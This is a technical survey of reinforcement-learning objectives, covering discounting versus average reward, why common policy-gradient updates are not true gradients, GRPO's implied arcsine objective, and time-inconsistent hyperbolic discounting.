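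In practice, people can look for the threshold by trial and error. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use discounting to shorten the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and each word fragment of reasoning multiplies that reward by γ. Suppose one method is always right after three steps and another is right 80 per cent of the time after two. If the first step is undiscounted, the methods are worth γ² and 0.8γ, so the reliable one is better when γ is above 0.8. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of policies and γ close enough to 1, discounting favours the most accurate policies and, among those, the ones with the shortest successful answers.

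On a set of school mathematics problems, discounting cut one model's average answer from 218 tokens to 170 while accuracy stayed at 91 per cent. To choose the discount factor γ, Ayoub and colleagues suggest lowering it until training accuracy starts to fall below that of a model trained without discounting. This works well when the undiscounted result is already available for comparison. In a task with no natural end and no such baseline, it is harder to know when to stop lowering γ.

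### Fixed starting points and random resets

The simplest reply to Naik and colleagues is to weight each state's value by how likely the agent is to start there. Ayoub and colleagues do this by averaging the discounted value over a fixed distribution of questions. This average is an ordinary objective, no matter how few policies are available. Naik and colleagues would not object to this case, because each question is a separate episode.

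The same step makes discounting an optimisation problem in a never-ending task too, so the title of their paper is too strong. The objection that it may be the wrong optimisation problem still stands. If the machine with lookalike states always starts in state 2, y scores 1.3 and x scores 0.7, so an agent that maximises this objective chooses y and gives up 0.4 per step forever in exchange for a better first step. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) raises the same concern, that discounted solutions depend on starting conditions which should not matter in the long run.

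Starting conditions do matter if the agent keeps being sent back to them. A constant chance of being switched off makes the discounted return equal to an expected total, and random resets have a similar effect in a task that never ends. Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, use this in a proof. After every step, with probability 1 − γ, the process returns to its starting point. The run then breaks up into cycles that last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and the expected reward in each cycle is the discounted return from the start. Dividing reward by length gives:

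average reward with resets = (1 − γ) × discounted value from the start

Suppose that after each step someone carries the robot to room A with probability 0.5. If the robot always chooses B, it spends half its steps leaving A, for a reward of −1, and half staying in B, for a reward of 2, so it averages 0.5 per step. If it always chooses A, it averages 1. These averages are half the discounted values of 1 and 2 in the table of policies for the two rooms. Staying in A is now the right decision, because a robot that moves to B seldom gets to stay there for long.

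Discounting and average reward are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, because a discounted objective is the average reward in a world with resets. *EVAL* (2025), a paper on average-reward learning, traces this connection to work by Anton Schwartz in 1993. The connection also lets us check whether a discount factor suits a task. With γ = 0.99, the world should restart about once every 100 steps, and the chance of a restart should not depend on what the agent does. If the world has no such restarts, the agent has trained for a different world from the one it is in.

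### Missing a goal within reach

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the mismatch has serious consequences. A robot at position 0 on a line has to reach position 5. Each step costs one more than the robot's current position, so the trip costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, with no further cost after the robot arrives. The robot can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 per step and doesn't move it.

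Without discounting, pushing against the wall forever incurs an infinite total penalty, while the trip incurs a penalty of 15. With γ = 0.9, the penalties are 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for the wall and about 11.43 for the trip, so the optimal policy stays at the wall and never reaches the goal. A robot that learns this policy has correctly optimised the discounted objective. The trip becomes the better choice only when γ is above about 0.916.

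Average cost gives the right answer in this version, since a robot that arrives and stops has a long-run average cost of zero. But Georgiev and colleagues show that it can fail if the task repeats. Suppose the robot returns to position 0 after each arrival, in one step that adds no cost. A round trip then costs 15 over six steps, or 2.5 per step, which is worse than the cost of 1 per step at the wall. The robot sets out only if each arrival earns a bonus of more than 9. The problem lies less in averaging than in costs that leave out the value of arriving. Georgiev and colleagues recommend defining costs in real quantities such as time, energy or money, and optimising those directly. This seems the sounder advice, since neither objective can make up for a benefit missing from the costs.

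### The costs of using average reward

A delay that eventually ends does not affect average reward. Suppose a robot in room A moves to B with a probability of one in a thousand at each step and stays there once it arrives. It wastes 999 steps on average, but its long-run reward per step is 2, the same as that of a robot that moves immediately. The constant in Blackwell's expansion is higher for the prompt robot (−3) than for the slow one (−1,002). The criteria that Allamigeon and colleagues study break ties in average reward with this constant, and then with further terms of the expansion. Discounting with a high enough γ breaks these ties automatically.

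Average reward is also harder to work with mathematically. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), its updates, unlike discounted ones, are not guaranteed to shrink the gaps between value estimates, however those gaps are measured, and its theory is less developed. Practical methods do exist. Naik and colleagues consider policy-gradient methods promising because the gradient of average reward has a simple formula, whereas the usual discounted update has a separate fault. *EVAL* mentions studies in which average-reward algorithms beat discounted ones at controlling simulated robots, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) trains its pricing agents on average reward, citing Naik and colleagues.

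Other researchers still use discounting, but as a way to achieve a high average reward. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) solves a discounted problem with the discount factor γ set close enough to 1 that the solution is nearly optimal for average reward. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, use ordinary Q-learning but change γ on a schedule during training, so no single γ defines the agent's objective. They prove that the estimates approach the best possible average reward, and that fewer samples are enough than earlier proofs for Q-learning had shown.

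*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that most leading algorithms optimise a discounted sum of rewards, but researchers who test them usually report the undiscounted total or average reward. When an agent trained with discounting scores well on these measures, that doesn't show that it maximises the discounted sum.

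## Checking whether training updates climb the stated objective

Training may not climb the objective its designer chose. For policy-gradient methods, we can check this exactly by comparing the training update with the objective's slope with respect to each of the policy's parameters. In the most popular methods, the update usually doesn't follow those slopes.

### The factor that programmers leave out

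The policy gradient theorem, which Richard Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, gives the slopes of the discounted return from the start of an episode:

gradient = expected sum, over steps t, of γ^t × ψₜ × Qₜ

Here ψₜ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the action at step t more likely (formally, the gradient of the logarithm of its probability). Qₜ is the discounted return expected from that action onwards. Discounting appears twice. Within Qₜ, rewards count for less the longer after the action they come. The outer factor γ^t gives less weight to later decisions, because all their consequences are further from the start.

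Most programs use a simpler update:

common update = expected sum, over steps t, of ψₜ × Qₜ

The common update still discounts the rewards that follow each action, but it gives every decision full weight, however late it comes. With γ = 0.99, the theorem gives a decision at step 300 about a twentieth of the weight of the first. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to programs storing the steps in a buffer and sampling from it uniformly. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a teaching text, also discounts the returns but does not reduce the weight of later decisions.

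Philip Thomas pointed out the discrepancy in 2014 and left open whether the common update might be the gradient of some other objective. If it were, training would still climb a fixed objective. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020), Nota and Thomas proved that the update need not be the gradient of any objective. They corrected and clarified the paper in October 2026 but kept the main result.

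### Why no function has this gradient

An objective with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, can be pictured as a landscape whose height is the objective's value. If the landscape is smooth, the slope in the θ₁ direction changes with θ₂ at the same rate as the slope in the θ₂ direction changes with θ₁. If these rates, called cross-derivatives, differ for an update, the update cannot be the gradient of any smooth function.

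In Nota and Thomas's example, an agent starts in state 1 and either continues to state 2 or quits. In state 2 it either collects a reward of 1 or leaves with nothing, and the episode ends. Each state has its own parameter θ, and the agent takes the good action there with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 at θ = 0 and has a slope of 0.25 there. The probabilities of continuing and collecting are p and q, and their slopes are p′ and q′. The discounted return is γpq, because the reward comes one step after the start.

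| | Entry for θ₁ | Entry for θ₂ | Both parameters at 0, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | γp′q | γpq′ | (0.1125, 0.1125) |
| Common update | γp′q | pq′ | (0.1125, 0.125) |

The common update's cross-derivatives are γp′q′ = 0.05625 and p′q′ = 0.0625. They differ by 0.00625, so the update is not the gradient of any function. The difference is (1−γ)p′q′, which is positive for all parameter values when γ < 1.

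Adding up gains along two routes also shows that the common update is not the gradient of any function. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 and then q from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an implied total gain of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.105. Raising q first gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.104. A gradient would give the same total for both routes, because they start and end at the same values of p and q.

The proof shows that the update isn't the exact gradient of any function, but an update can raise an objective without being its gradient. Training still goes well in this example because both entries of the update are positive, so it keeps raising both probabilities towards the best policy. The update points in the same direction as the gradient of p^γ × q and differs only in length. With two parameters, some function's gradient always matches the update's direction near any point where the update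 isn't zero, but with more parameters there may be no such function.

### An update that approaches the worst policy

Nota and Thomas's other main example is more worrying. One parameter sets the probability p of choosing action a₁ in every state, and γ is 0. The agent makes two decisions that matter:

| | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the first decision | 1 | −1 |
| Reward at the second decision | −2 | 2 |
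| Reward one step later, set by the second decision | 100 | −100 |

Always choosing a₁ earns 99 in total, and always choosing a₂ earns −99. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and a₁ is still better because it earns 1 rather than −1.

The common update nevertheless makes a₂ more likely. The first decision contributes 2p(1−p), and the second contributes −4p(1−p) because the 100 that follows has no weight when γ = 0. The total is −2p(1−p), which is −0.5 at p = 0.5 and negative for every p between 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes p towards 0, and the discounted and undiscounted returns approach −1 and −99, the worst possible values for both objectives. Either objective's true gradient would have raised p. The common update ignores later rewards, as the discounted objective does here, but gives later decisions the full weight they have in the undiscounted objective.

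A γ of 0 is extreme, and in this problem any γ above 0.01 would make the update raise p. But Nota and Thomas say that long tasks can produce similar examples with γ at 0.99 or higher. The failure also depends on the agent having to behave the same way in different states, as the robot with the broken sensor did. Function approximation normally links behaviour across states in this way.

### Discounted return, average reward or neither

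One suggestion is that the common update climbs average reward instead of the discounted objective. Thomas found that this is true for a variant called the natural gradient when the policy doesn't affect how often each state occurs. The machine with lookalike states meets this condition, so the common update favours action x, which has the higher average reward, even when the starting state makes the discounted objective favour y.

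When actions do affect later states, the common update can lie between the gradients of the two objectives. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) has an example that we can read as a machine with a start-up cost. Running earns 0.25 if the machine also ran at the previous step and −0.75 if it did not. Resting earns 0. The machine starts at rest, γ is 0.5, and it runs with the same probability p at every step. Always running averages 0.25 per step, so average reward favours it over always resting. But the start-up cost makes its discounted value −0.5, so the discounted return favours resting.

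| Update | Raises p if p is above |
|---|---|
| Gradient of average reward | 0.375 |
| Common update | 0.5 |
| Gradient of discounted return | 0.75 |

Each update lowers p when p is below that update's threshold. If training starts at p = 0.6, the common update leads to constant running, the best policy for average reward. If it starts at 0.4, the common update leads to constant rest, the best policy for the discounted return. At 0.5 the update is zero, so training stalls, although a lower p would still improve the discounted return. Someone who saw only the final policy could easily assume that training had maximised whichever objective that policy happened to suit.

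### Eight popular algorithms

Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a widely used code library, stable-baselines. All eight leave out explicit outer discounting, and only one of the papers points this out. Two of the papers, on A3C and ACKTR, state a false formula for the gradient. A third, on SAC, says that such methods optimise average reward and cites Thomas, who had shown this only under his condition. Nota and Thomas consider statements in three more papers misleading.

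The revised version limits its conclusion to what the proof covers, which is the expected update for the current policy, summed over an episode and with exact values for Qₜ. PPO, one of the eight, takes several steps on each fixed batch of data, and a fixed batch does define a function to climb. SAC reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomness. Although both leave out the same factor, their complete updates differ from the one in the proof. The result also does not hold in every problem, because the factor makes no difference when γ is 1 or an episode has only one step.

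### Convergence without a gradient

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, defends the common update by changing the goal to the undiscounted total reward per episode. The update then equals the correct gradient plus an error of at most a constant times 1−γ. In the two-state example, the undiscounted gradient with both parameters at 0 is (0.125, 0.125). The error in one entry is 0.0125 at γ = 0.9 and 0.00125 at γ = 0.99.

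Nota proves that the undiscounted gradient shrinks to zero if γ approaches 1 at least as fast as the step sizes shrink, for example with steps of 1/n and γ = 1 − 1/n. This is the usual guarantee for gradient ascent, though a policy with zero gradient may not be the best one. The error remains in programs that hold γ fixed. The proof also assumes a smoothness condition that standard neural networks rarely meet, as Nota concedes. Guo, Hu and Zhang, in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, similarly treat the discount as a "fictitious" device for tasks of limited length.

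An update can also have useful guarantees without following a gradient. Temporal-difference learning, which updates value estimates much as Q-learning does, generally doesn't follow a gradient either. Nota and Thomas point out that it still converges under standard conditions when it evaluates a fixed policy with a linear approximation. The error in its estimates is then at most a fixed multiple of the smallest achievable error. It seems right to judge the common update by the same standard, but the worst-policy example shows that no such guarantee can hold for every problem.

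Wang and colleagues prove that, in small problems, the common updates reach the best discounted return for any γ below 1 if they are computed exactly and every state has its own parameters and some chance of being the starting state. The updates weight the states wrongly, which changes how fast the policy improves in each state, but improving it in one state doesn't require making it worse in another.

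The wrong weights can even speed up training. Suppose the best policy spends 80 per cent of its time in state A and 20 per cent in B, while the discounted weights are 60 and 40. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the common update's remaining error is eventually (0.6/0.8 + 0.4/0.2)/2 = 1.375 times that of the correct update. If the time shares are 60 and 40 and the discounted weights 80 and 20, the ratio is about 0.92, so the common update is slightly faster. (The formula assumes one best action in each state, and equal step sizes for the two updates.)

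### What happens when researchers restore the factor

Restoring γ^t often makes training worse. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with and without γ^t on 12 combinations of simulated robot and discount factor. The version without it did better in 8 of the 12, even when they scored the policies by discounted return.

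Their explanation is that late steps in an episode resemble early ones, so learning from them helps the network form useful internal features. The factor γ^t all but discards this information. To test this, they reversed the sign of every reward after the point where γ^t falls below 0.05, which is step 59 at γ = 0.95. Learning from the late steps then misled the policy about the early ones, and the uncorrected version lost by a large margin in 10 of the 12 cases.

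Che, Vasan and Mahmood (2023), in *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods*, train a second network to learn the average of γ^t over all the times a state occurs, then weight each state's update by that average instead of by γ^t itself. The weights are still right on average but less noisy. On four simulated robots, the plain γ^t correction reduced the final score, while the averaged correction roughly matched uncorrected PPO. The averaged correction clearly beat uncorrected PPO on two control tasks, Mountain Car and Point Mass, where the states visited during training differed greatly from the starting states. It gave no gain on a simulated swimmer, where that difference was also large.

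A better update may also change only the speed of training. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) studies another correction that PPO omits, one for reusing a batch, and notes that without it PPO may just take a few more updates to reach the same solution. The exception is when an early mistake makes rewarded runs so rare that a batch contains no signal for correcting the mistake.

Updates can also fail to maximise the stated objective for reasons unrelated to discounting. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), the component that estimates values receives only part of the state. The expected update then reaches zero at a parameter value of 24.79, although the optimum is 1.649. Giving that component the full state removes the error.

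### The objectives behind reasoning models

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to questions. If we treat a whole answer as one action, each episode has a single step, so the outer factor makes no difference. The update is then the gradient of some function, but often not of the average success rate.

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) study methods that sample several answers to a question, score each as right (1) or wrong (0), and make the right ones more likely. Each method climbs the average of h(p) over questions, where p is the probability of answering a question correctly and h is an increasing function that depends on how the method weights the answers.

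GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. Its function follows in four steps:

1. The rewards for a question have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)).
2. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The expected update is the average of ψ × (reward − p)/√(p(1−p)).
3. The average of ψ over all answers is zero, so subtracting p makes no difference on average. The average of ψ × reward is the gradient of p. The expected update is therefore the gradient of p divided by √(p(1−p)).
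4. The function whose derivative is 1/√(p(1−p)) is 2 arcsin √p, so that is what GRPO climbs.

At a success rate of 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.3, and GRPO multiplies the gradient of p by 1/0.3 = 3.33. At a success rate of 0.5 it multiplies by 2. The harder question gets 1.67 times as much weight per point of improvement. Other methods weight the questions differently:

| Method | Function it climbs | Multiplier at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
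|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (raw rewards) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Training on correct answers only | close to log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, dividing by the variance | close to log(p/(1−p)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

GRPO favours questions that the model almost always gets right, as well as the hard questions it is known for focusing on. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, breaks this effect down into weights for correct and wrong answers, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The weights are 3 and −0.33 at p = 0.1, 1 and −1 at p = 0.5, and 0.33 and −3 at p = 0.9.

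A change to the model can raise one of these functions while lowering another. Suppose a small change raises success on the 0.1 question by 1 percentage point and lowers it on the 0.5 question by 1.5 points. The average success rate falls, but GRPO's objective rises because 3.33 × 1 is more than 2 × 1.5.

GRPO's objective is also not an expected utility. Suppose one model answers question A correctly 20 per cent of the time and question B never, and another does the reverse. Each averages 0.46 on GRPO's scale. Tossing a coin to decide which model answers gives a success rate of 10 per cent on both questions, which scores 0.64. Preferring a coin toss between two equally good options to either option violates the independence axiom. GRPO's objective gives every policy a number, but no way of scoring individual answers would rank policies in the same order by expected score.

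Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. They point out that the choice makes no difference at the optimum if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly every time. With a single question, all the functions rank policies identically. The choice matters when doing better on one question means doing worse on another, or when training stops early.

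The arcsine result assumes right-or-wrong rewards, answers sampled from the current model, and the true mean and standard deviation for each question. In practice GRPO estimates the mean and standard deviation from a small group of answers, so the group size affects the objective as well as the noise. With 16 answers per question, Davis and Recht's general formula gives multipliers of about 2.85 and 1.93 at success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, instead of the arcsine result's 3.33 and 2. With two answers per question, and ignoring a small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero, the multiplier is 1 at every success rate, and GRPO climbs the plain success rate.

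The derivation also leaves out two standard parts of GRPO, the clipping that limits how far each update can go and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Mroueh includes the penalty but not the clipping, and assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum. The success rate then settles above its starting level but not necessarily at 1. With a penalty strength of 1 and a starting rate of 0.1, Mroueh's formula gives 0.76 after one round and eventually about 0.45. In an experiment with a penalty strength of 0.1, a small language model's success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 21 to 37.5 per cent. As the formula predicts, the rate barely rose on problems that the model never solved at the start.

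## Checking whether later choices agree with earlier plans

Even when training finds the policy with the highest discounted return from the start of a task, the agent may prefer a different policy halfway through. Economists noticed this problem first. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan later. He concluded that in general the person would not keep to the plan, even if everything turned out as expected.

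Whether a person's later choices agree with their earlier plans depends on why they give some dates more weight than others. Strotz uses the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. The date's weight stays the same as it approaches if it matters because it is the person's birthday, but rises if it matters because it is near.

Suppose a person has 11 units to consume over three steps, and the utility of each step is the logarithm of the amount consumed. The weights are 1 for the present step, 1/2 for the next and 1/3 for the one after. The best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, so the person plans to consume 6, then 3, then 2. After the first step, 5 units remain, but the weights on the two remaining steps are now 1 and 1/2. The best division becomes 3.33 and 1.67, so the person consumes more than planned at the second step and leaves less for the third. Strotz uses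 the word "spendthrift" for someone who keeps doing this without noticing.

### A preference that reverses

These weights equal 1/(1+t), where t is the delay. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Suppose an agent with these weights and an agent that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 each choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 15 at step 6.

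| Weights | Time of evaluation | 10 at step 5 | 15 at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1+t) | Step 0 | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| 1/(1+t) | Step 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/(1+t) | Step 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| γ = 0.8 | Step 0 | 3.28 | 3.93 |
| γ = 0.8 | Step 4 | 8 | 9.6 |
| γ = 0.8 | Step 5 | 10 | 12 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15, is indifferent at step 4, and takes the 10 at step 5. When the rewards are far off, waiting the extra step reduces the reward's weight by a seventh, but at step 5 it reduces it by half. For the exponential agent the reduction is always a fifth, so the 15 is always worth 1.2 times as much as the 10. An impatient exponential agent can also be consistent, since with γ = 0.5 it would prefer the 10 at every step.

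People make similar reversals. Lattimore and Hutter's *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013) cites the finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks.

### The condition for consistent plans

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of weights at each age. They prove that its plans stay consistent in every environment if and only if, at each age, its weights on the remaining dates are proportional to its original weights on those dates.

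Proportional weights are enough to keep later choices consistent with earlier plans, because they only rescale the agent's utility, which doesn't affect its choices. They are also necessary, because if the ratio between two weights changes, some pair of rewards will make the agent reverse its preference. At step 0, the hyperbolic agent gives step 6 a weight that is 6/7 of step 5's, but at step 5 the ratio is only 1/2. The agent will therefore reverse its preference whenever the reward at step 5 divided by the reward at step 6 lies between 1/2 and 6/7, as it does for rewards of 10 and 15 (about 0.67).

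The condition allows weights that are not exponential, as long as the weight on each calendar date stays fixed. Suppose the weight on date t is 1/(1+t), counted from the agent's first step. At step 5, the reward of 10 still has a weight of 1/6 and the reward of 15 a weight of 1/7, so the agent still prefers the 15. An agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed date is also consistent, but one that always looks exactly ten steps ahead is not, because at each step it starts counting a date it had ignored before. Pitis's walker on the cliff is consistent even though the discount varies, because each move has the same multiplier whenever the walker evaluates it.

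If the weights depend only on delay, however, they have to be exponential:

1. Let w(n) be the weight on a reward n steps away, with w(0) = 1.
2. At step 0, the weights on steps 1, 2 and 3 are w(1), w(2) and w(3). At step 1, the weights on the same dates are w(0), w(1) and w(2).
3. The condition requires the first list to be a constant multiple of the second. If the constant is γ, then w(1) = γw(0), w(2) = γw(1), and so on.
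4. So w(n) = γⁿ.

Strotz reached the same conclusion for continuous time. Lattimore and Hutter also show that small departures from the condition cause limited loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value the agent loses, measured by its original weights, is at most the total change in the weights from each age to the next, plus an allowance for the distant future. Rounding errors in an exponential discount therefore cannot cause serious inconsistency.

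### Three ways to act on inconsistent preferences

When the weights violate the condition, what the agent does also depends on how it treats its own future choices. The following example adapts one from Lattimore and Hutter, changing the rewards to suit the weights 1/(1+t). The agent can take a reward of 9 at step 0, 16 at step 1 or 30 at step 2, and taking any of them ends the task.

| | 9 at step 0 | 16 at step 1 | 30 at step 2 |
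|---|---|---|---|
| Value at step 0 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Value at step 1 | – | 16 | 15 |

A naive agent makes the best plan by its current weights, takes the first action and then plans again. At step 0 it decides to wait for the 30. At step 1 the 30 is worth only 15 to it, so it takes the 16, which is the worst of the three outcomes by its original weights.

A committed agent binds itself at step 0 to wait until step 2, and gets the reward of 30. Strotz calls this precommitment. His paper's epigraph is Odysseus's order that his crew tie him up and ignore his pleas for release.

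A foresighted agent that cannot commit to a plan in advance works backwards. It predicts that it would take the 16 at step 1. That is worth only 8 at step 0, so it takes the 9 immediately. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually carry out. If the decision-maker at each step is treated as a separate player, the result is an equilibrium in which no player can gain by changing only its own action, even in situations the agent never reaches.

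### Whether one utility describes each agent

No single utility function over rewards and dates describes the naive agent. If it had to make a binding choice at step 0, it would choose the reward of 30 over the reward of 16. When its choice isn't binding, it ends up with the 16, although the 30 was available.

Lattimore and Hutter give a more extreme case. An agent can stop at the first step for a reward of 1/2, at the second for 2/3, at the third for 3/4, and so on. It counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. At every step it plans to stop at the next one, because the reward there is larger, so it never stops and gets nothing. Any utility that gives positive weight to every reward would rank this outcome last.

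Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced similar procrastination in a simulation. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or earn 1,000 by choosing the other action six times in a row. At one setting of the hyperbolic curve, it planned at each of the 200 steps to take the 4 now and begin the longer course at the next step. It collected 792, while an agent that followed the longer course throughout collected 33,000. None of the ten values of γ tested caused inconsistent actions. Neither did the other hyperbolic settings, so an agent can have inconsistent weights without acting inconsistently in a particular environment.

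A single utility, the sum of rewards with the weights fixed at step 0, describes the committed agent. The agent's later valuations may differ, but they no longer affect what it does. A frozen policy does not need the contract that might bind a person to a plan, because it already contains an action for each step and does not plan again. The state must include the current step, because the action can depend on it. When the choice is between 16 now and 30 at the next step, this agent takes the 16 at step 0 but waits at step 1.

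The foresighted agent is harder to describe with one utility. Suppose the middle reward is 14 instead of 16. The agent now predicts that it will wait at step 1, because the 30 will be worth 15 to it then, so it passes up the 9 and gets the 30. When the middle reward was 16, it took the 9. Changing a reward that the agent never takes has reversed its choice between the 9 and the 30, and no fixed weights on the dates can produce both rankings. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of problems to prove that some equilibrium policies do not maximise any discounted sum. A utility that fit this agent would have to depend on the rewards it could have taken along the way as well as the ones it receives.

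In some problems, however, a single utility function fits an inconsistent agent's choices exactly. In the consumption example, the naive person and the foresighted one both consume 6, 3.33 and 1.67. A consistent person with calendar weights in the ratio 18:10:5 would match them whatever the initial stock, so an observer who saw only the consumption could not tell the three apart. The observer could identify the foresighted person by offering to lock in the original plan for a fee. Only the foresighted person would pay, because the other two expect to follow their plans anyway. Strotz describes his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine as this kind of commitment, since it cost him some interest.

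### Hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning

In 2019, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* introduced a practical way to train neural networks with hyperbolic weights. The network estimates returns for many values of γ at once, and the program combines them into one value for each action. The combined value has hyperbolic weights because the average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1+t). The program then takes the action with the highest combined value. This choice depends only on the current state, so at each step the program counts delays afresh from the present, as the naive agent does.

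Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, object that the value function and the policy must also depend on time. The reason is clearest if the discount represents the risk that the task will end. Suppose the chance of surviving each step is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of surviving t steps is then 1/(1+t), which gives the hyperbolic weights.

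An agent that has survived five steps has evidence that the risk is low. Its chance of surviving the next step has risen from 1/2 to (1/7)/(1/6) = 6/7. Suppose it has to choose between a reward of 10 now and 15 at the next step. At the start of the task it should take the 10, because waiting is worth 15 × 1/2 = 7.5. After five steps it should wait, because waiting is worth 15 × 6/7 ≈ 12.9. The agent may be in the same state both times, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot get both choices right.

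Schultheis and colleagues therefore divide the weight on each future date by the chance of having survived until now. This scales all the remaining weights by the same factor, so it satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. An agent that updates its beliefs this way prefers the 15 at step 0 and still prefers it at step 5. Uncertainty about risk explains why an agent would be more patient about distant choices, but it does not justify abandoning the plan later. The reversal in the first table happens because the agent restarts its discounting from the current step, as if it had learned nothing from surviving.

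*Decoupling Time and Risk* uses the same idea for tasks with separate steps. Its method values actions as Q-learning does, but replaces γ with the ratio of the next step's weight to the current one's. In the three-step example, the ratios are 1/2 and then 2/3. At step 1, waiting is worth 30 × 2/3 = 20, which is more than 16. At step 0, waiting is worth 20 × 1/2 = 10, which is more than 9. The agent therefore waits for the 30, as the committed agent does. The paper calls this policy time-consistent, meaning that it stays optimal for the objective set at the start. Economists would call this precommitment, which the paper says its method assumes.

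The paper tests this method on 50 Atari video games against an agent that uses the 2019 approach. The time-dependent agent scored higher in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. Some of this advantage came from having the elapsed time as an input. When the other agent also received this input, the time-dependent agent scored higher in 33 games, and the median improvement fell to 8 per cent.

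These scores don't directly show which agent better maximises the hyperbolic objective, because they are based on the rewards collected in each game. As a game goes on, the time-dependent agent puts more weight on its most far-sighted estimates, which may raise its score. Far-sightedness is probably not the whole explanation, because an agent that always acted on its highest γ lost to the time-dependent one in 36 games, though it did not receive the time.

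### Learning an equilibrium with later selves

Cao and Wang (2026) say in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that earlier reinforcement-learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting mostly aim at precommitment. Several 2026 papers instead try to compute what a foresighted agent would do.

Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many actions and observations and the distant future is given little enough weight, but there may be more than one. In the example where the agent never stops, stopping only at odd steps and stopping only at even steps are both equilibria. The first yields 1/2 and the second 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use consistent weights.

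Their theorem lets the policy depend on the whole history. A policy that depends only on the current state may have to randomise to be an equilibrium. Suppose an agent with weights 1/(1+t) has a chore that gives a reward of −4 when done and 10 one step later. Doing the chore now is worth −4 + 10/2 = 1, doing it at the next step is worth −4/2 + 10/3 = 1.33, and never doing it is worth 0. The current self therefore prefers to leave the chore to the next self if later selves always do it, but prefers to do it now if they never do. This means that neither always doing the chore nor never doing it is an equilibrium, but doing it with a probability of about 27 per cent at each step is. Cao and Wang prove that equilibria with randomisation exist even with infinitely many states, provided the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and the rewards and transitions between states meet certain limits.

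Finding an equilibrium can be much harder than finding an optimal policy. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues study agents whose γ changes with age. They prove that computing an exact equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, so in the worst case the running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. With a constant γ, computing an optimal policy takes only polynomial time. They also give an algorithm for approximate equilibria, in which no self can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

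Policy iteration, the usual method for finding optimal policies, can also cycle when discounting isn't exponential. It evaluates the current policy, switches to the actions that look best given that policy, and repeats. With exponential discounting, each round improves the policy or leaves it equally good. But in the chore example, "always do it" leads to "never do it", which leads back to "always do it".

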